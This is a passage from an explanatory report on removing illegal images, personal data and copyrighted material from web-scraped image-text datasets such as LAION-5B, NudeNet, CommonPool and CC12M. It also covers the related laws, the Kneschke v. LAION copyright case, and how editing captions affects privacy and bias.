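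It isn't clear how much the illegal images contributed to what these models can do. The Stanford report says they probably had some influence, but that a generator can also produce abuse images by combining things it learned separately from legal pictures. Removing known illegal files is therefore necessary but not enough to make an image generator safe. Thiel suggested more drastic changes to the training data, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children. Cretu et al. (2025) found that current detectors miss some children in a dataset, which makes the second option hard to carry out.

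Outsiders can't run the same check on WebImageText. Thiel suspects that models trained on secret data have the same problem to varying degrees. He worried that people would treat his report as an argument against openness, even though openness had made the investigation possible.

### NudeNet, a dataset for training filters

The next well-documented case was NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites that researchers use to train safety filters to detect nudity. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it knew or suspected nearly 680 of the images to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 of these images showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew about.

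That is about one image in a thousand, compared with one matched link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Canadian reviewers also looked at the pictures and counted a wider range of material. A much higher rate is also expected because NudeNet consists largely of sexual images from the web. This count is probably too low as well, since the review covered only material the charity already knew about.

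The dataset was available for download from June 2019 until the website that distributed it removed the images after a notice from the charity. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works the charity reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. A team that only runs the classifier doesn't have the illegal files, but anyone choosing a ready-made NSFW filter still has reason to ask what its makers trained it on and whether they checked those images against a hash list.

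### Amazon's million reports

Companies also find illegal images in their unpublished training data. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 that involved both generative AI and child sexual exploitation, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them. Excluding Amazon's, more than 12,000 reports concerned CSAM in AI training data, so other organizations are also scanning their data and finding it.

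Amazon found child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for training, removed it before training its models, and reported it to NCMEC. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI," and news reports presented the numbers for the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. The public misunderstood Amazon's reports for months, until Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed where the material came from. Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year, 380,000 out of 485,000, involved no AI-generated images.

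Amazon told Bloomberg that a high percentage of its 1.1 million reports were false positives because it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" for its scans. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset, but when every match automatically becomes a report, the false positives hinder an organization that is trying to find victims.

NCMEC couldn't act on Amazon's reports. According to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC said they didn't include the files, their hashes or where they came from. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information for useful reports. A builder can avoid this problem by recording the source address, download time and hash of every file, and by agreeing on a reporting procedure with a child-protection organization before the crawl begins. The builder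 can drop both strict and loose matches from the dataset, but a report should state how strong the match was.

### Laws on testing and scanning

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, lets the government create a legal defense for people it authorizes to test whether AI models produce illegal images. Before the Act, a company that tested its own model this way risked committing a crime if the model produced such an image. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that developers therefore couldn't find out whether their safeguards worked.

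The defense takes effect through further regulations and covers approved people testing technology. It doesn't give general permission to collect illegal images, so someone cleaning a dataset still needs hash lists. The Act also contains a new offense concerning AI models made to generate abuse images, but in August 2026 its official text showed that section as not yet in force for England and Wales.

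US Congress' *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill that would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write voluntary guidelines for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in web-scraped datasets. Developers and data collectors who followed them would be protected from lawsuits over that work, unless they acted recklessly, with gross negligence or with intent. This could encourage small organizations to scan their data, since they may now fear getting into trouble if they find something. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the bill in July 2025, and BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it as in committee in mid-2026.

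### What the EU makes companies disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to describe what they do about illegal content in a public summary of their training data. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2025 to new general-purpose AI models put on the EU market. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Each summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

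Section 3.2 of the template covers the removal of illegal content, particularly CSAM. It requires a "general description of measures taken" and lists blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, but not hash matching. A company doesn't have to state which lists it used, when it last checked its data or how much it removed. Under the notice, such measures are "advisable" when the data are likely to contain illegal material, so the template itself makes only the description compulsory. A company could complete this section correctly by describing a keyword filter much like the one that failed for LAION.

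Another section of the summary could be more useful for tracing old copies. Companies have to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public training data of the same type. If a company trained an image generator on LAION-5B, the summary should list it, and readers could ask whether the company used the original or the cleaned version. The rules apply to model providers, so an organization that only publishes a dataset doesn't have to file anything.

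Few companies complied at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched until January 2026 and found five summaries, including one from Microsoft that wasn't labeled as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. For transparency in the section on illegal content and copyright opt-outs, they gave Microsoft's summary 52% and the other four between 92% and 100%. These grades measure how clearly and completely a company filled in the form, so a high score doesn't mean that its filter works.

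Since August 2, 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that don't publish a summary. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That month, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for its Grok model didn't mention removing CSAM. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, has since found 80 summaries, and its page *GPAI Training Transparency* says the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

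## Removing personal data and copyrighted pictures

Hash matching works for abuse images because child-protection organizations maintain lists of them. Nobody keeps such a list for passports, CVs or family photos, so dataset builders have to find personal data with imperfect detectors or wait for complaints. Copyrighted pictures are even harder to filter out, because most photos on the web belong to someone and few image files show whether the owner allows copying.

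### What an audit found in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines personal data in CommonPool, the DataComp project's pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. In April 2025 the team downloaded CommonPool's smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs (0.1% of the whole). About 2.7 million of the images were no longer available.

The auditors used software to read any text inside the images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio, a program that looks for names, addresses and ID numbers, on that text and on the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and addresses in 370,000. But it made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for ID numbers, so the auditors checked flagged image-caption pairs by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

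Researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. In 142 image-text pairs, the text linked a person's full name to their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

A keyword search for CVs led to 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible CVs or cover letters that didn't obviously belong to an invented person. For 168 of these, the auditors found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page that matched the document in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Most listed contact details such as phone numbers, and 112 included a physical address, though only 11 of these were clearly home addresses. Some mentioned disabilities or criminal records.

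The audit scaled three of its counts up to the full pool, with 95% confidence intervals:

| What the auditors counted | Found | Estimate for all 12.8 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CVs and cover letters of people they could find online | 168 in 12.8 million pairs | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pairs from sites certified under US children's privacy rules | 315 in 12.8 million pairs | 272,000 to 358,000 |
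| Images with human faces, none of which the face detector found | 854 in 100,000 images | 100 to 119 million |

The first estimate is a minimum, because the search used English keywords and many job seekers have no public profile. Scaling up all 805 documents would give about 805,000, though some of the documents may be templates. Only 14 of the 315 pairs in the second row showed a child's face, and many of the others had no personal data.

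CommonPool's download script also saves each photo's Exif data, the information that a camera embeds in the file. In the sample, 102,000 images had a location entry. The auditors re-extracted 5,000 of these entries and found precise coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests that about 29,000 images in the sample contain them. Training a CLIP model doesn't require Exif data, so dataset builders can avoid this problem by not saving it.

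Hong and colleagues dispute the common argument that scraping pictures is acceptable because they were already public. They say that someone who posts a CV for employers hasn't agreed to its use in AI training, and that collecting scattered pages in one place makes people easier to find. The argument is weakest for third parties. Some of the CVs gave contact details for references or the birth dates of the applicant's children, who presumably had no say.

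Laws also differ on whether they protect personal data that is already public. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about an identifiable person even if anyone can see it online, but California and Oregon exempt much of what people have made public themselves.

### Blurring faces

CommonPool consists of links to images, so its builders couldn't blur the images directly. They ran a face detector called SCRFD on them and published the coordinates of a box around each face it found. The download script blurs the area inside each box. Users can turn the blurring off, and anyone who wants to collect faces can use the same coordinates to crop them from the images.

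In the builders' own test, SCRFD found 90.5% of the faces, and 75.9% of its detections were actual faces. Amazon's commercial Rekognition software did better on both measures, with 93.8% and 86.1%.

To find faces that SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face and SCRFD didn't. The auditors looked at these images and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. The estimate for the full pool is therefore

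$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8 \text{ billion} \approx 109 \text{ million images}$$

This number is probably too low. It leaves out faces that both programs missed, and about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but fewer than Rekognition did. However, most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square, and would be hard to recognize. Some were still easy to identify from context. A name appeared in the caption or the image in 52 of the 854 cases, and 48 of the images showed children.

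Blurring faces seems to reduce overall accuracy very little. CommonPool's builders trained CLIP models with and without blurring and got similar results on their tests. However, most such tests are about objects, animals and places, so they would barely detect a loss of accuracy on faces. MetaCLIP, which Meta trained on images with blurred faces, was worse than OpenAI's model at recognizing facial expressions. Blurring should do little harm to a model that doesn't need to recognize expressions.

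Blurring faces doesn't stop a model from learning about race and gender. Models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool still classified both much better than chance. They may have used hair, clothing and surroundings, or learned from the faces that SCRFD missed.

### Photos of children in LAION-5B

In June 2024, the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding links to personal photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. A month later, it reported the same for Australian children. One photo showed two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. According to Scripps News, the organization's researcher Hye Jung Han found 170 photos from Brazil and 190 from Australia.

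Han examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. Scaling her counts up to the whole dataset would be wrong. If those entries had been a random sample, LAION-5B would contain at least 190 million photos of Australian children, many times the number of children in Australia. She must have searched selectively, so her results show that such photos are easy to find but don't show how many there are.

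LAION says Han sent it 399 links in two batches. It says it confirmed private information in only some of them and found nothing sensitive in many others. It removed every match anyway. Human Rights Watch counted 720 children, presumably because many photos showed more than one. The two organizations may also have used different standards. A class photo without names could look harmless to LAION, but someone who knows the school could still identify the children.

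LAION had confirmed on June 1 that the first photos were in its dataset and promised to remove them. By August 16 it hadn't told Human Rights Watch that they were gone. The cleaned dataset came out two weeks later. The delay probably mattered less than it would have a year earlier, because LAION had already taken the original dataset offline.

### What deleting a link leaves behind

When LAION deletes a link, the photo stays in old copies of the dataset and on the website that hosts it, so other crawlers can still collect it.

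LAION told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photos off the internet, and that this was the best protection against misuse. Removing a photo at its source also protects it from every future crawl, but parents have to know that the photo is in a dataset, and they may not control the page it is on. Copies also spread to other servers. Of the 168 CVs in the CommonPool audit, 54 came from a Microsoft Bing image server and 53 from a Pinterest one. Someone who deletes a CV from their own website may not know about these copies.

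Neither kind of deletion changes a model that has already learned from the picture. Hong and colleagues cite research that extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators, which makes LAION's denial that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim hard to defend as a general claim. That research doesn't show that anyone could extract the children's photos. A CLIP model can't produce pictures, but it can learn to connect a face with a name, as OpenAI's models did with celebrities. The surest way to undo this is to retrain the model without that picture and its caption.

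### Opt-outs and who has to do the work

To opt out of a dataset, a person has to suspect that they are in it and then find their picture among billions. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's list of links, works with a tool from Spawning AI that lets people search for their data and ask for its removal. LAION used to offer a search page for LAION-5B and recommended it to people looking for their own pictures. The page is now offline, though anyone with enough technical skill can still run the software. A search tool like this also helps strangers gather pictures of a particular person.

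Finding a picture in a dataset may not be enough to get it removed. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators replied that LAION didn't host the images, so the website that did was responsible. The person then had to persuade the website to remove the records, which it may have had no right to publish.

Website owners can opt out for all their pages at once with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Common Crawl obeys these files, but CommonPool uses its snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites only began restricting AI crawlers in 2023. CommonPool's download script doesn't check robots.txt again. It does obey a separate tag that servers can send with each image, so a site that has blocked crawlers in robots.txt must also send the tag with every image. The script requests the whole file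 before it checks the tag, so the owner still pays for the traffic.

Some owners refuse access altogether. The auditors couldn't download 2.7 million images, and for 19% of them, roughly 500,000, the server denied permission. Some of these opened normally in a browser, which suggests that the servers were blocking the script as a crawler. The captions and URLs of the denied images remain in CommonPool.

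Dataset builders can take over much of this work by checking robots.txt at the time of download, dropping images that look like identity documents or CVs, and handling removal requests directly. They can also replace names in captions, as Google did for CC12M. But Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing only some personal data can lead a model to memorize more of what is left.

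### Kneschke v. LAION

None of the filters described so far screens for copyright. CLIP-score filtering even favors stock photos, which companies sell licenses for. The datasets' own licenses don't establish whether the photos can be used legally. CommonPool's license, for example, allows commercial use but covers only the table of links and captions.

A German stock photographer named Kneschke sued LAION over one such photo. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LAION downloaded a preview of the photo from an agency's website in the second half of 2021 and used software to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like." LAION's published dataset contains only links, so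 the dispute is about the copy LAION made while filtering.

A dataset builder who filters by CLIP score has to copy every candidate image, including those they later discard. Curating with a keyword list requires fewer copies because the builder can select images before downloading them.

LAION relied mainly on two exceptions in German copyright law for text and data mining, which means analyzing works automatically to get information such as patterns and trends:

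| | Section 44b | Section 60d |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with lawful access to the work | Research organizations with non-commercial aims |
| Can the owner opt out? | Yes, but for works online only in machine-readable form | No |
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Left open | Covers LAION |
| Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | Covers LAION, because the opt-out wasn't machine-readable | Covers LAION |

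The regional court dismissed the claim because the research exception applied. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) stresses that the case was about copying an image to build a dataset, not training a model on it.

The appeal court agreed that LAION had built the dataset for research, according to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). It went further and held that building the dataset was itself applied research, because it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. Companies can use LAION's data too, but this didn't matter to the court because no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

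The court accepted that Kneschke could rely on the agency's opt-out notice. But the notice was an ordinary English sentence, and he hadn't shown that machines could read it in 2021. This reasoning may not help someone who downloads images today, when language models can easily read a website's terms of use. A company building its own dataset should be especially careful, since it can't use the research exception and depends on the absence of a valid opt-out.

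Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on September 3, 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy, which left open whether an exception allowed it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, because it produced the information that the picture and the text matched.

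Koch also said the court would have to refer any open questions to the EU's Court of Justice, because the German exceptions are based on an EU directive. A few days later, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to do so. The Federal Court plans to announce its decision on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it refers the case, a final ruling could take much longer.

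A separate dispute is whether the mining exception also covers training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that Section 44b covers copying works to assemble training data but not training the model itself (LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025)). A year later Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, disagreed in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he considers training generally covered, as long as developers don't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion isn't binding, but the court often follows such advice.

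### LAION's video dataset

In August 2026, while the Kneschke case was still open, LAION and several research institutes released LAION-BVD. It contains 1.3 billion links to online videos, along with 300 million captioned video frames that can be used to train CLIP models.

The ethics section of *LAION Big Video Dataset*, a project page by Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, limits the dataset to research and rules out commercial use, which LAION-5B's license permitted. It encourages users to respect creators' copyright and follow the law and the platforms' terms, and it warns of biases and stereotypes. The section doesn't mention faces, personal data or a way to opt out, though the page links to a separate privacy policy.

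Hochlehnert and colleagues added no safety filters when they collected the dataset's videos, because YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate what people upload. These platforms remove harmful videos, but they have no reason to remove an ordinary family video or one whose owner doesn't want it used for AI. The largest category in the dataset is "People & Blogs," with 22% of the videos.

The team downloaded 80 million videos through a residential proxy network, which sends requests through home internet connections. The team says the purpose was reliable access. Such a network also makes it harder for websites to recognize and block a crawler. In the ethics section, the team asks users to follow the platforms' terms but doesn't discuss whether its own download followed them.

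## Replacing names in captions, and what happens to group words

Dataset builders can also protect people by editing captions instead of images. Google edited the captions in both of its Conceptual Captions datasets, CC3M (2018) and CC12M (2021), in different ways and for different reasons. It did not design either edit to delete words such as "woman" or "elderly", although a later paper describes CC12M that way.

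### From "Harrison Ford" to "actor"

Google built CC3M to train models that write captions, which have trouble with names. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) trained one such model on captions that still contained names. It captioned an image of the singer Jimmy Barnes at the Sydney Entertainment Centre as Justin Bieber performing at the Billboard Music Awards. The model had learned to include a famous name in concert captions without learning to identify the performer.

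Google therefore replaced names with hypernyms, more general words for the same kind of thing. Its language software found the names of people, places and organizations, and its Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, supplied the general words. The program also deleted dates, phrases such as "in Los Angeles", and names or numbers that modified a noun. Finally, it merged repetitions, so "Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart" became "actor and actor" and then "actors".

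These rules removed some information about social groups as a side effect. "A Pakistani worker" became "a worker", because the program treated the nationality like any other proper name in front of a noun. In an example from Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra" became "actor", which removed both her name and the title that revealed her gender. But no rule applied to ordinary words like "woman" or "boy".

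Google also discarded about 20% of the captions because the rewriting had left them too short or inconsistent. Of the remaining captions, it then kept only the about 55% in which every recognized concept occurred more than 100 times in the data. "Baguette" and "bridle" were among the concepts this removed.

### CC12M's PERSON token

Changpinyo and colleagues dropped nearly all of this for CC12M. They wanted data for training models that would later learn many different tasks, and they suspected that harder captions would teach such models more, so they kept place names and brands. "Zanzibar" never occurs in CC3M but occurs 1,138 times in CC12M, and "Chevrolet" occurs once in CC3M and 12,181 times in CC12M.

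Models trained on a random quarter of CC12M, about 3.1 million pairs, performed about as well at captioning and image search as models trained on the 3.3 million pairs of CC3M. The heavy rewriting of CC3M's captions seems not to have helped this kind of training, though the two datasets also differ in their filters.

The only caption edit Google kept for CC12M was replacing people's names. Its language software detected the names, including those of celebrities, and substituted a PERSON token. This changed about 25% of the captions, or 3.1 million. Changpinyo and colleagues say the step is necessary to protect the privacy of the people in the images, and they don't give bias as a reason.

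The token helps privacy through its effect on the CLIP loss. Suppose a batch has photos of two actors, both captioned "PERSON at a film premiere". The text encoder gives the two captions the same embedding, so they are equally similar to any given photo. The probability of choosing the right caption for either photo therefore can't exceed 1/2, and that photo's term in the loss can't fall below ln 2, about 0.69. Learning to tell the two faces apart could lower it further only if the captions kept the names.

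Replacing a name with PERSON doesn't make a caption anonymous. One CC12M caption describes PERSON as the first US president to attend a sumo tournament at a particular arena in Tokyo, and anyone can look up who that was. An ordinary person's job title, school and town can also narrow down who they are.

The software also mistakenly replaced some words that weren't names. The tags for a picture of a sea turtle include "Aquarius" and then "Capricorn And PERSON", so the software probably mistook another star sign for somebody's name.

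### Whose names the software misses

Changpinyo and colleagues don't report how many names their software missed. Tests of similar products suggest that the misses may fall unevenly. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) inserted names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats and ran three products that find and hide personal data. They took the names from mortgage applications, New York birth records and the US Congress, all of which had information on race or ethnicity. These are the shares of names that each product missed:

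| Names | Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' first names, equally common in both groups | Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| | White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York children's first names | Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| | White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |
| Full names of members of Congress | Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
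| | White or other | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

All three products missed fewer names overall when given full names. For Google's product, the gap between Asian and white names fell from 32.6 percentage points for adults' first names to 5.4 for full names, but for the other two it was about the same in both tests. Not every gap disadvantaged a minority. In another comparison of equally common first names, Google's product missed 12.4% of Hispanic names and 18.5% of white ones.

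If the software used for CC12M missed 7.3% of names, the rate in this test for all members of Congress, and each affected caption had one name, about 245,000 captions would still contain a name. People from the groups with higher miss rates would be overrepresented among them. The true number of missed names could be quite different, because the test used Google's Data Loss Prevention, which isn't the product Google used for CC12M.

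Language models make this kind of mistake too. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real but unusual names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place, a company or a mineral. The models found 20 to 40% fewer of these than of common American first names. In a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, models took the surname for a substance. Newer generations generally missed fewer names, but the words they labeled as names were no more likely to be names.

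False detections also damage captions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that two widely used tools, spaCy and Presidio, frequently labeled invented place names such as "East David" as people. In an image dataset, that error would replace a town's name with PERSON. Short captions give the software little context, so a builder should check a sample of them for both missed names and false detections, with names from every language and region in the data.

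### What CC12M did not remove

Ghate and colleagues, who compared bias in 131 CLIP models, were wrong to describe CC12M as stripped of mentions of social groups and to think that the purpose of editing its captions was to reduce bias.

A later passage in the same paper is more accurate. It says CC12M replaced names with a generic "person" token, suggests this may have reduced bias, and leaves the question to future work. But it calls the replacement "hypernymization", a step Google applied to CC3M and expressly left out of CC12M. The datasets' similar names may explain the mix-up.

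The suggestion is reasonable because names carry information about groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites evidence that language models can correctly identify the self-reported race of 75 to 85% of people from their names alone. Replacing names removes that signal from the captions, whatever the intention. But this doesn't show that models trained on CC12M are less biased, and it certainly doesn't show that deleting group words would reduce bias.

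Changpinyo and colleagues provide direct evidence that the group words stayed. They looked at the words "man", "woman", "young", "old", "black", "white", "asian", "african" and "indian" in the captions, and reported "no large biases" in how these occurred with each other or with other words.

The paper describes this limited check in one paragraph, without counts, tables or a definition of "large", and calls it preliminary. "Black" and "white" also describe shoes and kitchens, so it is hard to know what counts of these words show about people without separating the different uses. An appendix includes a warning to users that the data may have unwanted biases.

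The check also considered only words, which can give a different gender balance from the images. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) sorted CC3M's validation images by the gender words in their captions, and counted 901 as male and 945 as female. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues paid people to look at the images themselves. Among the validation images they labeled, 1,950 showed only men and 1,617 only women, a lead of about a fifth for men. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different rules. Perhaps captions are more likely to mention gender when the person is a woman.

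Counting people instead of images makes the gap wider. Of the 35,347 people that Garcia and colleagues had labeled across the training and validation sets, 63.6% were men and 62.5% were white. The labelers described 42.8% of the women as posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5.1% of the women as doing sports, compared with 26.9% of the men. We can't tell whether CC12M is better or worse by counting words in its captions.

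### Three captions in four versions

The table shows how each kind of edit changes three invented captions. The CC3M versions were written by hand using Google's published rules, so Google's software might have produced something slightly different. Group-word removal here means deleting every word on a list of terms for gender, ethnicity and age, including pronouns.

| Version | Caption | Gender in the words | Ethnicity in the words | Age in the words |
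|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Elderly Korean woman Kim Soon-ja sells kimchi at a market in Busan | woman, name | Korean, name, kimchi, Busan | elderly, name |
| CC3M style | person sells kimchi at a market | none | kimchi | none |
| CC12M style | Elderly Korean woman PERSON sells kimchi at a market in Busan | woman | Korean, kimchi, Busan | elderly |
| Group words removed | Kim Soon-ja sells kimchi at a market in Busan | name | name, kimchi, Busan | name |
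| Raw | Dr. Fatima Hassan with her patients at a Cairo clinic | name, her | name, Cairo | none |
| CC3M style | person with her patients at a clinic | her | none | none |
| CC12M style | Dr. PERSON with her patients at a Cairo clinic | her | Cairo | none |
| Group words removed | Dr. Fatima Hassan with patients at a Cairo clinic | name | name, Cairo | none |
| Raw | Young black man gets a haircut at a barbershop | man, barbershop | black | young |
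| CC3M style | no change | man, barbershop | black | young |
| CC12M style | no change | man, barbershop | black | young |
| Group words removed | gets a haircut at a barbershop | barbershop | none | none |
| **Image, in every version** | no change | visible | visible | visible |

CC12M's edit hides who the woman in Busan is but keeps the description of her. Group-word removal keeps her name, from which a reader can infer much of what was deleted. A reader could even guess her approximate age, because Soon-ja was a popular name for girls born around 1940. A dataset builder who wanted neither names nor group words in the captions would have to make both edits.

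The CC3M version of that caption has lost more than either, because the rules replace the whole phrase around a name, as they did with "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra". But the same rules leave the description of the man in the barbershop unchanged, because his caption has no name in it. So in CC3M, whether a group word was kept could depend on whether the caption also named the person.

### Why bias can survive without the words

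Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos captioned "surgeon", 800 of men and 200 of women, and the builder deletes "man", "woman" and similar words from all the captions. Four fifths of the "surgeon" photos still show men, so the association bias in the data is unchanged.

Deleting gender words from captions might even strengthen the model's association between "surgeon" and men. If the captions say "male surgeon" and "female surgeon", CLIP can match the person's appearance to "male" or "female", and the scrubs and operating room to "surgeon". After the deletion, "surgeon" is the only word left to match with a man's appearance. Measuring the size of this effect would require an experiment, but there is no reason in the training loss to expect the bias to disappear with the words.

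Other words in the caption also stand in for the missing ones. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) introduced a way of measuring this. They replace every gender word in a caption with the same neutral marker and train a classifier to guess the gender of the person from the rest. If $s_a(y)$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct gender $a$ for caption $y$, the score for a set of captions $D$ is

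$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(y,a)\in D} s_a(y)\,\mathbb{1}[f(y)=a]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the guess $f(y)$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. A classifier with nothing to go on is right half the time with a confidence of one half, which gives 0.25, or 25 on the scale they use. Captions that people had written for COCO, a standard set of photos, scored about 39. When the team ran the test on captions written by a model, a white dress and an umbrella pointed to a woman, and a baseball player throwing a ball pointed to a man.

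Garcia and colleagues ran this kind of test on CC3M and reported plain accuracy. Their results imply that with gender words hidden, the classifier guessed gender correctly for about 73% of the original captions, compared with 50% by chance. With age words hidden, it picked the right one of four age groups a little over half the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Captions also contain traces of skin color. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that people who wrote captions for COCO used different words for images of lighter- and darker-skinned people, even after controlling for how the images looked. Removing every such trace would mean deleting words for dresses, sports, food and places, which would leave captions that hardly described the pictures.

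Removing group words reliably makes the model less useful. "Woman repairing a bicycle" and "man repairing a bicycle" both become "repairing a bicycle", so training no longer rewards CLIP for telling the two pictures apart. Someone who searches for an elderly woman with a walking stick gets worse results, and so does someone looking for pictures of Black doctors to make a brochure less stereotyped. The dataset builder also can no longer count group words before and after each filter.

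Even writing the list is difficult. Removing "black" and "old" from every caption also removes them from captions about black shoes and old towns, so the model learns less about colors and buildings. Cabello and colleagues left "male" and "female" off their list because they suspected that captions use these words more often for things other than people. They also left off "actor" because some people use it for women too.

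### An experiment with gender-neutral captions

Cabello and colleagues replaced gender words with neutral ones rather than deleting them, so "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". They used three kinds of models that combine images and text: LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP. They didn't use CLIP, but ALBEF and BLIP learn partly as CLIP does, by matching images with captions.

All the models had already trained on ordinary captions. The team trained them for one more pass over COCO or CC3M, gradually raising the chance of a neutral caption from 15% to 100%. They worried that a sudden switch would make the models forget what they had learned. For comparison, they trained models for an extra pass on unedited captions. They then trained each model on specific tasks, such as answering questions about pictures.

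For most of the models, accuracy then differed less between pictures of men, women and people of unstated gender, on one set of questions and in searches for images or captions. Overall accuracy changed little in most cases. The larger ALBEF model found the right picture for a caption 85.9% of the time before training on neutral captions and 85.1% or 85.5% after, depending on which neutral captions were used. But one LXMERT model fell from 54.4% to 50.2% on the same task. Another LXMERT model improved on several tasks, but the comparison with unedited captions showed that the gain came mainly from the extra training.

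The effect on stereotypes was much less clear. Cabello and colleagues measured whether the models exaggerated the links between gender and answers in the training data. After training on the neutral captions, one ALBEF model exaggerated them less on one set of questions, while BLIP exaggerated them more. They found no consistent effect across models and tasks.

They also used captions that didn't mention gender to search for pictures. All the models, neutral or not, mostly returned pictures without a stated gender, but the rest included twice as many pictures of men as of women. Much of this imbalance probably comes from the pictures available, since the validation images they list for this dataset include 345 of men and 207 of women, a ratio of 1.7 to 1.

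Image generators show a similar pattern. Garcia and colleagues labeled 100 Stable Diffusion pictures by hand, and for prompts with neutral words such as "person" they counted 47.4% men and 35.5% women. Writing "person" in every caption doesn't make the dataset neutral, because a model can still learn to associate the word with the majority's appearance.

The experiment provides some evidence that neutral captions can make a model's accuracy more even. It provides only weak evidence about the effects of building a CLIP dataset without group words, because the models had already learned those words and didn't forget them. Most results also come from a single training run, and the experiment covers only gender.

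### Captions written by AI

A builder can use an AI model to generate a new caption from each image instead of editing the alt-text. This removes product codes and other useless text. It also removes most names of private individuals, because a model usually can't identify them from the image alone, although it may still name a celebrity, correctly or not. If the builder also gives the model the old alt-text, the model can copy names and slurs from it.

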